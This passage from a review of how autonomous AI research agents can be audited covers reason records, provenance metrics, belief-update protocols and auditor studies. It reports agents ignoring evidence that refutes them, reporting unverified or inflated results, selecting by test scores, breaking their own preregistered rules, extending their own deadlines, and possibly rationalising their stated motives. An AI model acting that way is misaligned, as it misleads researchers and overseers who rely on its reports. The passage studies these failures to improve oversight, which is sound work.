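                         but would take until tomorrow night
             rejected:   smaller batches for C (no time)
```

| What a reviewer might ask | Plain log | Provenance graph | Reason record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did dataset C leave the plan? | Yes, after some searching | Yes | Yes |
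| What prompted the change? | Only if the agent happened to mention it | Three candidates | The instruction to finish by morning |
| Could the study have kept C? | Only if she finds the critic's message | It shows the suggestion but not what became of it | Yes, with smaller batches and another night |
| Had the planner already seen poor results on C? | Yes, if the harness logs every file the agent opens | Only if the list of inputs is complete | Not reliably, because the agent writes it |

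The last row shows why a reason record cannot replace the log. An agent that dropped C because the early results looked bad could still write "no time". Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that agents may rationalise, and suggest comparing what an agent reports with an independent record of its tool calls. That comparison can expose a false report of what the agent did, but may not reveal whether its stated motive was false.

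Their example also shows why a trace should record the evidence for rejecting an alternative as well as the reason. The agent investigating the database rules out a network partition, a fault that stops machines from reaching each other, because "All nodes reachable". It cites its first step as proof, but that step only looked up the addresses behind a name, which does not test whether the machines at those addresses respond. The conclusion may be right, but the cited step does not establish it, and a reader can notice this only because the trace records which step the agent relied on.

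Vispute and Kadam have used the design only in a preliminary deployment and have not yet fully evaluated it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gives some independent support for writing reasons down at the time. In its experiments, it was hard to trace which evidence had changed the beliefs of agents that simply planned and tested hypotheses, so its protocol ties every belief change to a specific piece of evidence.

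### Four measures of auditability

A laboratory that keeps such records will want to know whether they are any good. Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, which consists of four measures:

```
provenance coverage =
    claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims
provenance soundness =
    citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations
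contradiction transparency =
    conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all such conflicts
audit effort =
    average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim
```

To calculate soundness, an automated checker scores how strongly each source supports the claim that cites it. A citation counts as valid if its score exceeds a threshold, which each field chooses for itself.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the scores with a constructed example about whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. An agent finds four sources and makes three claims. If it goes straight from sources to claims, only one claim has a valid path (coverage 0.33), one citation in four is sound (soundness 0.25), and the agent reports none of the conflicts (transparency 0). If it records its intermediate reasoning and the conflicts, it scores 1.0 on all three measures. Because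 the example is constructed, it is not evidence that recording the reasoning produces better scores in practice.

Coverage and soundness have to be separate because a paper could have perfect coverage and still have a wrong number in every sentence. The claim of 87.4, for example, counts towards coverage because it leads back to a real table, but it fails on soundness because the table gives a different number.

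Contradiction transparency is the hardest of the four to calculate. The denominator includes conflicts that the system missed, so somebody has to find those first. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute for measuring audit effort. This seems risky, since a 300-page report and a single table cell would each count as one source.

They also define a research agent as auditable if verifying its claims takes much less effort than generating them. This made sense when research was expensive, but if a system can write a paper for $15, as The AI Scientist did, an expert would have only a few minutes to check it before verification cost more than generation. It would be more sensible to compare the cost of checking with what the same study would have cost a human team.

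The standard has a larger gap in explaining changes, because all four measures apply only to claims in the finished output. A paper that claims "little loss" could score perfectly even if the trace no longer showed that the claim was once "no loss". It would be easy to add a fifth measure, the proportion of changed claims and plans for which the trace gives a trigger and evidence.

### Keeping the branches that failed

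Explaining a change usually means showing what the agent tried before it. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) want researchers to publish a package of files, called an agent-native research artifact, and to treat the paper as one view of it. Its four layers are the scientific argument, the code, the raw evidence, and an "exploration graph" of everything the project tried. For a decision, the graph stores the choice, the alternatives and the evidence. For a dead end, it stores the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. For a change of direction, or "pivot", it stores the trigger and the rationale.

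Each event also carries a label for its origin: the user, an AI suggestion, an AI action, or a revision by the user. An AI suggestion keeps its label until the researcher explicitly confirms it. This would help in a dispute over responsibility, because the trace doesn't record a suggestion as the researcher's decision just because nobody objected to it.

Liu and colleagues tested packages that software had compiled from papers, code and old logs. They asked a language model 35 questions about failed attempts at research engineering tasks. It answered 81.4% correctly from the packages and 15.7% from a conventional write-up and code. The write-ups did not contain the failures, so the gap shows that ordinary papers leave out nearly all the information about failed attempts.

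Agents then tried to improve on existing solutions to five of the tasks, with and without the record of failures. On all five, the agent with the record made a useful start sooner. On one, it began building a library of code after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to notice the same idea. On another, the agent without the record tried a method at 19 minutes, abandoned it when it visibly failed, and tried it again at 350 minutes, having forgotten the first attempt.

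The agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On a fourth, it kept to a design recommended in the record, while the other agent found a way to compress the input that wasn't in the record. Five tasks are too few to show how often a record of failures will hinder an agent. Such a record hinders a reviewer less, because she is trying to judge the work rather than think of something new.

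In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) found another reason to keep more than the final state. Their agent adapted methods from 30 papers to a recommendation system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, taking several rounds for each. For 22 of the 30, the last round was worse than an earlier one, so anyone who saw only the final result would have underestimated most of the methods.

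Their system, however, reviews completed rounds before drawing findings from them. It groups the rounds that tested the same change, excludes invalid or confounded ones, and assesses what the rest establish. Of 14 candidate claims, the system turned eight into recommendations and one into a warning, and withheld the other five. Each record it keeps includes the context, the change, the outcome, the evidence and the conditions under which the finding applies. The warning came from three failed attempts on four datasets to revive an inactive component. Under it, later agents should look for the cause before they adjust the settings again.

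Recording the conditions under which a claim holds does not ensure that the next agent will respect them. When a controller decided whether old records applied to new tasks, it chose to apply four, and only one of those choices matched the reference answer.

*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a "Git-like" protocol that concentrates on the history of changes. Git is the system most programmers use to store successive versions of their files. It can show that a line changed from 87.4 to 84.7, but it does not record that the line is a claim. XScientist stores hypotheses, experiments, claims and reviews as separate types of object, with links such as "supports", "refutes" and "supersedes". A correction creates a new object that supersedes the old one. Failed and cancelled experiments stay in the history, as long as the system recorded them and nobody deletes the only label pointing to their branch.

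XScientist differs most from ordinary version control in how it merges branches. Two branches of a project can have compatible files but incompatible conclusions. When XScientist merges them, it records the rule used to choose between the conclusions, so a reviewer can see whether the agent weighed the evidence or just took the larger number.

Luo tested the protocol on 20 real analyses of a public breast cancer dataset. He made six copies of each and damaged each copy in a different way, for example by changing a result or removing code. XScientist rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted the 20 originals. Plain Git and a simple hash of the whole folder did equally well. However, Git listed the files that had changed, while XScientist named the broken link or the altered result. The more specific reports should save a reviewer time, but Luo did not measure whether they do.

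### Plans committed before the experiments

An agent that can write its reasons after seeing the results can usually find a good one. Fixing the plan in advance makes this harder. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent chose its own research questions and carried out five studies with no scientific advice from people. It had to commit each plan to an append-only record before running the experiments that used it, and to mark which claims were exploratory. The agent marked 54 of the 83 claims in the five final papers as exploratory, so about a third rested on analyses it had planned beforehand.

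The last study shows why the committed plan was useful. The agent asked whether numerical summaries of satellite images help match wetlands with similar flooding patterns. Before it saw any results, it planned control tests with scrambled summaries and wrote a rule for how to qualify its claim if the controls did as well as the real data. The controls did do as well, but the draft's abstract still reported the improvement and did not apply the rule.

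A reviewing agent from another company's model family reran the study, compared the draft with the plan and raised this as its only critical finding in the series. The first agent then rewrote its main result to say that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established". The reviewer could have objected that the controls looked bad even without the earlier rule, but the rule let it show that the agent had broken its own standard, which is much harder to dispute.

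A committed plan also makes human changes visible. Fujimura had registered a series of five runs that excluded a pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and end the series one run early, and disclosed this as a deviation. The stated reason, that the pilot used identical settings, explains why the pilot could count but not why the series needed to be shorter. Readers can question the shorter series only because the original plan is on record.

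Append-only records can still contain mistakes. In three of the five runs, the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took the timings from a separate agent's records.

Some designs go further and block a change until its record exists. In *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), an agent can try out a change to its code at any time but can commit it only after linking it to a hypothesis. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) applies the rule "no durable state change without a record" to memories and plans as well. It illustrates the rule with a flood rescue in which a model confidently predicts that a route will work, although its own reliability scores give reason to doubt this. The system withholds approval, sends a drone to look, revises the claim and approves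 a different route. Chang and Chang leave testing to later work. Blocking should at least prevent empty fields, but an agent that can't proceed without a reason has an incentive to supply any reason that passes.

### Minimum fields for a change

These designs overlap considerably, but no common format exists. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents a research assistant that keeps its own laboratory notebook, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record. Regulated laboratories already have to give a reason when they alter recorded data, so many scientists are familiar with this practice. The table below combines the fields a reviewer would need and fills them in for the two worked examples.

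| Field | Changed claim | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | claim_23: "The method scores 87.4" | plan_1: datasets A, B and C |
| New version | claim_24: "The method scores 84.7" | plan_2: datasets A and B |
| Trigger | A failed check by metric_checker_v2 | The researcher's instruction to finish by morning |
| Evidence | The score in run7_metrics, with its location and value | The log of the failed run and the estimated time with smaller batches |
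| Reason | The draft had misreported the table | Keeping C would have taken another night |
| Rejected alternatives | Rerunning the experiment, because the table was not in doubt | Smaller batches for C, for lack of time |
| Who or what approved it | The checker, with no person involved | The planner, with no person involved |

The researcher told the planner to finish by morning, but she did not approve the loss of a dataset and may not have known that her instruction would cause it. A trace must therefore record the trigger and the approval in separate fields, even when the same person is behind both. The approval field must always be filled in, because a reader might take an empty one to mean that she had agreed.

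Some changes need only a short entry. The correction from 87.4 to 84.7 could be recorded automatically, since a program found the error and the evidence is a single number. The change of plan needs a longer entry because it affects what the study can show. Any claim that refers to three datasets is now out of date, and all such claims can be found through the lineage.

### How fine-grained should the records be?

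Yin and colleagues call granularity the hardest open question. If a system completed the seven fields above for each of the 307 file edits in Viswanathan and colleagues' run, the reviewer would have 2,149 entries to read, most of them trivial. If it completed them once for each of the thirteen families of approach, she would have only 91. She could read those quickly, but she would miss any error inside a single file.

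*Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, describes a participant who confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan but later found an implementation mistake that affected the result. Another participant followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent set out its options and reasons. The recommendations may have been good, but a tidy rationale could also make people less likely to check the details.

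Claims have a similar problem, because "The new schedule is faster and equally accurate" could count as one claim or two. If the trace has evidence only for the speed, a system that treats the sentence as one claim may report full coverage, while a system that splits it will report 50%. Laboratories could improve their scores just by writing longer claims, so comparing laboratories requires first agreeing on where one claim ends and the next begins.

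Yin and colleagues suggest recording in tiers. The system would give most files a lightweight identifier and hash, store detailed evidence for selected claims, and expand other parts of the record when an audit requires it. This works well for files, which an auditor can open later, but less well for an agent's reasons. An agent asked a month later why it chose a setting can only guess from the same log that everyone else has.

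A practical rule would be to log every action briefly and require a full entry only when the agent departs from a committed plan or changes a claim it has already recorded. In the invented study, full entries would cover the missing dataset and the change from "no loss" to "little loss", but not hundreds of routine edits. They would miss the tuning tool's flawed default, because that setting was not in the plan and the agent never changed it.

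## Do these systems change their beliefs because of evidence?

A reason record is useful only if the recorded reason led the agent to change its conclusion. An agent that would have written "little loss" whatever the experiments showed can still name a trigger and some evidence for the change. Before a laboratory relies on such records, it needs to know whether evidence changes these systems' beliefs at all.

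Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They analysed 626 of the traces. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of these traces and never updated a belief in 71%. In only 26% of them, an agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.

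In one run, the agent had to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the ester as its final answer. In another run, it retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

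### How a model labelled the traces

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the traces in two passes. It first marked each message as a hypothesis, test, judgment, commitment or final answer. Every tool output counted as evidence. On the second pass it added links, for example to show that evidence informed a judgment or that one hypothesis replaced another. Each label and link needed a supporting quotation. Software then searched the resulting graphs for patterns.

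| Pattern | What the software looked for | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | A piece of evidence that no later step uses | 68% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no link to a test | 53% |
| Fixed belief | No revised hypothesis anywhere in the trace | 71% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence that leads the agent to replace a hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

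A trace counts as "ignored evidence" if the agent left even one output unused, so the 68% figure is a share of traces, not of evidence. An agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some unused, which may be why Claude, the best performer of the three, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35%. The rate was also higher in tasks that followed a set workflow (82%), where much of the output is routine, than in tasks that required the agent to test hypotheses (60%).

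The labelling instructions may have raised the figure further, because Claude was told to leave out a link if it was uncertain, and a missing link counts as ignored evidence. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels in a sample of 25 traces, but they were judging labels Claude had already assigned, which is a weak check for missed links.

The figures on revision need similar caution. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the hypothesis, and an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no need to change it. There is also no human comparison, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that people too fail to look for evidence against their own ideas unless they have been trained to. The individual cases are more convincing than the percentages, because submitting a structure one has just ruled out is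 unreasonable however the labels are read.

Newer models have since replaced all three that Ríos-García and colleagues tested. GPT-OSS-120B revised its beliefs after refutation in 13% of its traces, GPT-4o in 21% and Claude in 41%. (Their appendix text gives far lower figures for GPT-4o and Claude, but the ones used here fit the overall 26%.) If stronger models revise more often, current ones may do better than the headline figures suggest.

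### Contrary evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and record where the error that ruined each run began, whether anything contradicted it and how the agents responded. The error typically began about a fifth of the way through.

In 68 of the runs, or 72%, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 41 of these runs the agents never mentioned the evidence, in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged, and in seven they acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

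Agents took a corrective step in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned in another form. A reviewer reading the trace of such a run would see a change of plan with a sensible trigger and could easily mistake it for a correction.

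The study sampled only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents heed contrary evidence. An agent that noticed a contradiction and fixed the error would often have succeeded, which would have excluded its run. The tasks were question answering and programming rather than research. Wang and colleagues do not report having several people check the labels, but for 88 of the runs they compared the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that people had marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs.

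### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof that nobody can tell from a trace alone whether the agent would have answered differently if the data had been different. For any trace, one can imagine two agents that would both have produced it, only one of which would have changed its answer. To find out which kind of agent produced the trace, one has to change the data and run the agent again.

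Zhang and Li tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one version of the data with the evidence intact, one with it removed and one with it reversed to point to a different answer. In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, then asked the agent a question whose correct answer was PECAM1: which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels? The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

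The agents ran on newer models than those in the April study. Those using Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the evidence was removed, they reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but usually still gave the original answer. Only 41% of their answers were correct on the original data and also responded to both changes.

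Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, though a biologist might reasonably keep it out of distrust for data that contradict a well-known fact. The multiple-choice format also pushed agents to pick an answer. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit they earned for the original answer once its evidence was gone.

When Zhang and Li replaced each gene name with a meaningless code on ten questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had already been able to analyse the data, but what they knew about the genes competed with the evidence.

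*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a similar case in simulated physics. An agent had to find the law for a drag force that grew with speed to the power of 1.6. Its own analysis gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler. The reported law still predicted unseen data well enough to pass the test. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, so this example doesn't show how often this happens.

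Agents can also change their beliefs too much in response to evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether five models' beliefs moved too much or too little as they worked through a series of problems, such as choosing which proteins or reaction conditions to test next. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of belief, because if it could, it would already have made that change. The models' beliefs moved too far towards new data, and the first batch of results replaced most of what they had believed before.

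The tasks may explain the difference. A model has often learned which gene marks a type of cell, but there is no textbook answer for which of thousands of untested proteins is best. If this is the reason, a reviewer should worry that an agent will dismiss contrary evidence when it confirms something familiar, and that it will overreact when it explores something new with only a few noisy results.

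### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

One response is the protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, which ties every change of belief to evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi, who designed it, call it the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It consists of a registry that stores the hypotheses and a set of tools through which the agent can change them. A hypothesis goes through the following steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agent states the hypothesis, something observable that it predicts, and a prior, which is the probability the agent gives it before testing.
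2. **Test.** The agent runs a simulation or analysis with its ordinary tools.
3. **Evidence.** It attaches the result to the hypothesis and marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.
4. **Gate.** For a computation or analysis, the agent must certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. If it does not, the registry keeps the evidence but does not let the belief move.
5. **Update.** The agent states a new probability and its rationale, and the registry links both to the evidence.
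6. **Verdict.** The agent can declare the hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2.

A hypothesis is in one of five states: proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant. The agent uses the dormant state for hypotheses it cannot test any further, and it must give a reason. The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if the originals have a verdict or some evidence attached. The registry never overwrites an entry.

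Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions in materials science. Each asked which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for a family of compounds, and why. On one question, the agent gave a textbook explanation a prior of 0.50, then refuted it after testing and lowered the probability to 0.14. It refined the idea and gave the new version a prior of 0.58, but refuted that too, lowering it to 0.18. A reader can follow this sequence in the registry without searching through the agent's messages.

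### A belief that falls from 0.35 to 0.16

Another hypothesis in the registry began with a probability of 0.35. The agent attached one piece of evidence against it, lowered the probability to 0.16 and declared it refuted, which the rules allow when the probability is below 0.2.

The agent chose the number 0.16 and did not calculate it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

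```
odds before the evidence:   0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54
odds after the evidence:    0.16 ÷ 0.84 = 0.19
change in the odds:         0.54 ÷ 0.19 = 2.8
```

The update is therefore justified if the result was about 2.8 times as likely to occur if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, for example 70% likely if false and 25% likely if true. This is fairly modest evidence, and an expert could judge whether the simulation was at least that informative. The protocol does not ask the agent for this ratio, but it would be a useful field to add because people can argue about it more easily than about 0.16 alone.

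Bayes' rule also assumes that each piece of evidence is new. If the agent attached the same result again in different words and updated by the same ratio, the probability would fall from 0.16 to about 0.06. Neither the gate nor the thresholds would prevent this.

The strength of evidence the agent needs to reach a verdict depends heavily on its prior, and the agent gave higher priors to hypotheses it had built from earlier ones. The table below uses the same arithmetic to calculate how strong the evidence must be for either verdict, given the average prior for each kind of hypothesis.

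| Kind of hypothesis | Average prior | To be supported, evidence must be likelier if true by | To be refuted, evidence must be likelier if false by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.35 | 7.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Inspired by another | 0.56 | 3.1 times | 5.1 times |
| Refined from another | 0.70 | 1.7 times | 9.3 times |
| Merged from several | 0.81 | Already above the threshold | 17 times |

An average merged hypothesis qualifies as supported before its own evidence has raised its probability. Its high prior may be fair, because the earlier hypotheses had evidence behind them. But it means a merged hypothesis needs almost no evidence of its own to meet the same two thresholds that are demanding for a new idea.

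No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5, and all of them ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. They could distinguish between these explanations by giving the agent a plausible but false hypothesis with a prior of 0.8 and seeing whether the agent comes to reject it.

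### The comparison with a planning agent

Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared their agent with one that made a plan, carried it out and then revised it. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same scientific tools, and each did three runs. Of the planning agent's steps, 83% were tests and 0% were belief updates. The agent with the protocol usually updated a belief right after attaching evidence.

The 0% is weak evidence that the planning agent never changed its mind. Each use of the protocol's belief-updating tool that changed a probability counted as a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool and no instruction to state its beliefs, so it could have changed its mind without producing a step that counted. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that a suitable prompt might have brought such updates out. The comparison also measures how the agents worked, not whether their conclusions were right.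 It does support the narrower claim that planning alone did not leave a record of changing beliefs.

The gate's obvious weakness is that the agent certifies its own evidence. In the invented study, the agent could have certified the comparison of training schedules without noticing that one schedule had received too little tuning. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing this certification with automatic checks or an independent auditing agent. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a stricter rule for agents that learn from repeated tasks, under which a later, independent episode must confirm a hypothesis formed in an earlier one. A research system could similarly require a fresh simulation or dataset before each verdict.

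The protocol also depends on a capable model. When Takahara and Mizoguchi switched to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the model left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any of the results. The registry stayed tidy even though the agent had not used it for its work.

### Truth maintenance systems

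In 1979, long before language models, Jon Doyle worked on a related problem and described a truth maintenance system. This program stores one or more justifications for each belief, and each justification lists the other beliefs it rests on. The program keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When a premise fails, the program also withdraws any other beliefs that have lost their support.

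In the invented study, separate results from datasets A and B might each support the claim that the shorter schedule works on at least one dataset. If the comparison on B turned out to be unfair, a truth maintenance system would keep that claim because the result from A still supports it, but it would withdraw the stronger claim that the schedule works on both.

Language models often abandon an answer that the remaining evidence still supports. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when a different candidate had the highest score, but kept their original choice only 46.7% of the time when it had the highest score and was still right. They seem to have treated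 the loss of one reason as a cue to change the answer.

Having the models write out a short chain of reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%, but telling them to review the remaining evidence helped little. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems might well do better. The mistake is still worrying for research, because someone reading a trace can take a large revision for open-mindedness even when the original claim was still justified.

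The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol stores the links between evidence and beliefs but leaves the agent to decide what follows from them. If somebody later finds a bug in a simulation, the belief rules do not automatically lower the probability of every hypothesis that relied on that simulation. A truth maintenance system would extend the correction to those hypotheses, but someone has to specify what justifies each belief, and the system cannot judge whether an unfamiliar plot counts against a theory.

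*PACMI* (2026) combines the two approaches for an agent's memory. A language model, working within fixed rules, judges how new evidence bears on stored memories. The system then invalidates any memories that depended on a failed premise. It marks old memories as superseded instead of deleting them, because they still correctly answer questions about what the agent believed earlier.

A system can keep the full history for auditors without having the agent work from all of it. *LongHarness* (2026) presents a system that answers questions from very large document collections. When its developers let it add evidence to its working store but not revise what was there, accuracy fell by 3.8 points on one version of a benchmark and 10.0 on another. An agent could work from a current view, like the Argonne profile's, without changing the permanent log.

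### Better reasoning or better paperwork?

A protocol could improve how an agent reasons, or it could just make the agent describe the same reasoning in scientific terms. The strongest evidence for the second possibility comes from *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026). Smith built an agent that wrote algorithms for finding short patterns in DNA. The agent had to state a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each attempt, then fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with the result. One of its algorithms outperformed a standard tool and ran 11 times faster.

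Smith then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones had helped. The full procedure did worse than independent attempts by the same model and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. A minimal version, which gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt, did best. The worksheets made the process look more coherent but did not improve the score.

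This was one researcher's work on one main task, which suited repeated guessing because a program could score every attempt. Explanations of a crystal structure are harder to score, so researchers studying one have more need of a record showing which explanations the agent tested. Smith also found that the procedure affected which solutions appeared but did not produce better ones.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that changing the scaffold, their word for the harness, cannot repair an agent's reasoning. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, while the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. But they compared two simple scaffolds, neither of which had a registry of beliefs. The small difference between those two doesn't show what a protocol with enforced rules would do.

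Elsewhere, explicit structure has improved results. When *LongHarness* replaced its structured conclusions with free-text notes, accuracy fell by 6.8 and 7.8 points on the two versions of the benchmark, although the notes could hold the same information. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with a record of what they had observed made better decisions when they also had explicit beliefs about where unseen objects might be. These are search and navigation tasks, in which it helps to keep track of what one doesn't yet know. Research also requires giving up attractive ideas, which neither experiment tested.

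A record of beliefs can help a reviewer even if it does nothing for the agent. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) tested agents in games where players must work out who is lying. Agents with explicit beliefs won more often, but the paper stops short of attributing this to better reasoning. It sees the main benefit as observability, because a reviewer can compare each action with what the agent was supposed to believe at the time. (Whether the stated belief was the one that guided the action is a separate problem.)

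Counting belief updates cannot show whether the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol improves reasoning, because the protocol requires the agent to record them. A more direct test would use Zhang and Li's method to compare the same model with and without the registry, on both original and reversed data. If the registry changed only what the agent records, the model would follow the reversed evidence equally often with and without it.

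A laboratory could run a small version of this test on its own system. In the invented study, the researcher could swap the labels of the two training schedules in a copy of the results and ask the agent to draft its claim again. If the new draft still favoured the schedule with the same label, she would know that the claim had not come from the results, whatever reason the agent had recorded. She could also replace the schedules' names with codes until the agent had finished its analysis. Scientists already use this kind of blinding to keep their expectations from influencing their findings.

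## Do fuller traces let auditors find more errors, and at what cost?

A researcher who runs her own system can swap the labels in its data and run it again, but a journal editor usually has only what the laboratory sends, which may be just the paper. Full logs take effort to store and share, so it matters how many more errors an auditor finds with them.

### Selective reporting in two systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking a flattering measure of success, and reporting selectively once the results were known. They invented a task that neither system could have encountered before, which was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three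 triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

Neither system peeked at the test data, but both sometimes used data of their own without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues had flipped some labels, which capped accuracy at 80% in some runs and 70% in others, but AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had often tested its methods on a fragment of the supplied data or on a dataset it had made up.

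Selective reporting was the most serious problem. In machine learning, researchers normally fit a method to training data, use validation data to choose between versions, and use the test data once, at the end. If they choose by test score instead, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose five methods are equally good and chance typically moves each test score by a point. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average, and readers can't detect this if the paper reports only the winner.

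To find out whether the systems chose this way, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidate results from each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and let each system's selection mechanism choose again. A mechanism that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. AI Scientist-v2 never chose the candidate weakest on training and validation data in 200 trials with the original scores, but chose it 49% of the time with the reversed scores. Agent Laboratory's figure rose from 1% to 10%.

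The experiment shows that the bias exists but not how much it inflates a typical paper's results, because test and validation scores rarely conflict this sharply in a real project. The bias probably matters most when the candidates have similar scores, because chance then determines which one is selected.

### The same audit with and without logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an automated auditor could catch the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 100 projects with it and 100 without. Some faults were too rare to collect, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For example, they changed a project's code to put test data into the training set and altered the logs to match. They told the auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fault to look for, and it answered yes or no.

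| Fault | Faulty projects flagged, paper only | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, paper only | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Flattering measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

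The auditor's overall accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. For selective reporting, the logs and code doubled the share of faulty projects the auditor caught and barely changed the false alarms. This makes sense because the evidence for selective reporting is the set of runs that the paper leaves out. Even with all the logs, the auditor still missed a third of these cases.

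Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) report a larger gain in the journal version of the study, from 53.7% to 81.5%. The direction of the result seems secure, but the exact figures depend on the design. The auditor had a description of the fault it was looking for, whereas a real auditor would have to consider every fault at once. Faults inserted deliberately and copied into the logs may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally. The main comparison adds logs and code together, so an editor who could demand only one would not know which to choose.

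### Altered claims in three agents' records

A later experiment compared different records with each other rather than with no records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves the agents' conversations, the results and a version of the code in a checkpoint after every query. The paper compares this system's records with those of Kosmos, an autonomous research system from Edison Scientific, and those of a general coding agent run in a loop. All three had built programs to classify variable stars.

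Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, for example by raising a number, deleting a caveat or mentioning a validation step that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor scored an F1 of 0.965. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged one sound claim would score 0.96. With only the reports, the auditor scored 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for Kosmos and 0.32 for the coding agent.

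Audits of the other two systems' full records scored lower than 0.965, and the gap grew when weaker models did the auditing. The misses are informative because the evidence was there:

| Records | Alteration | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
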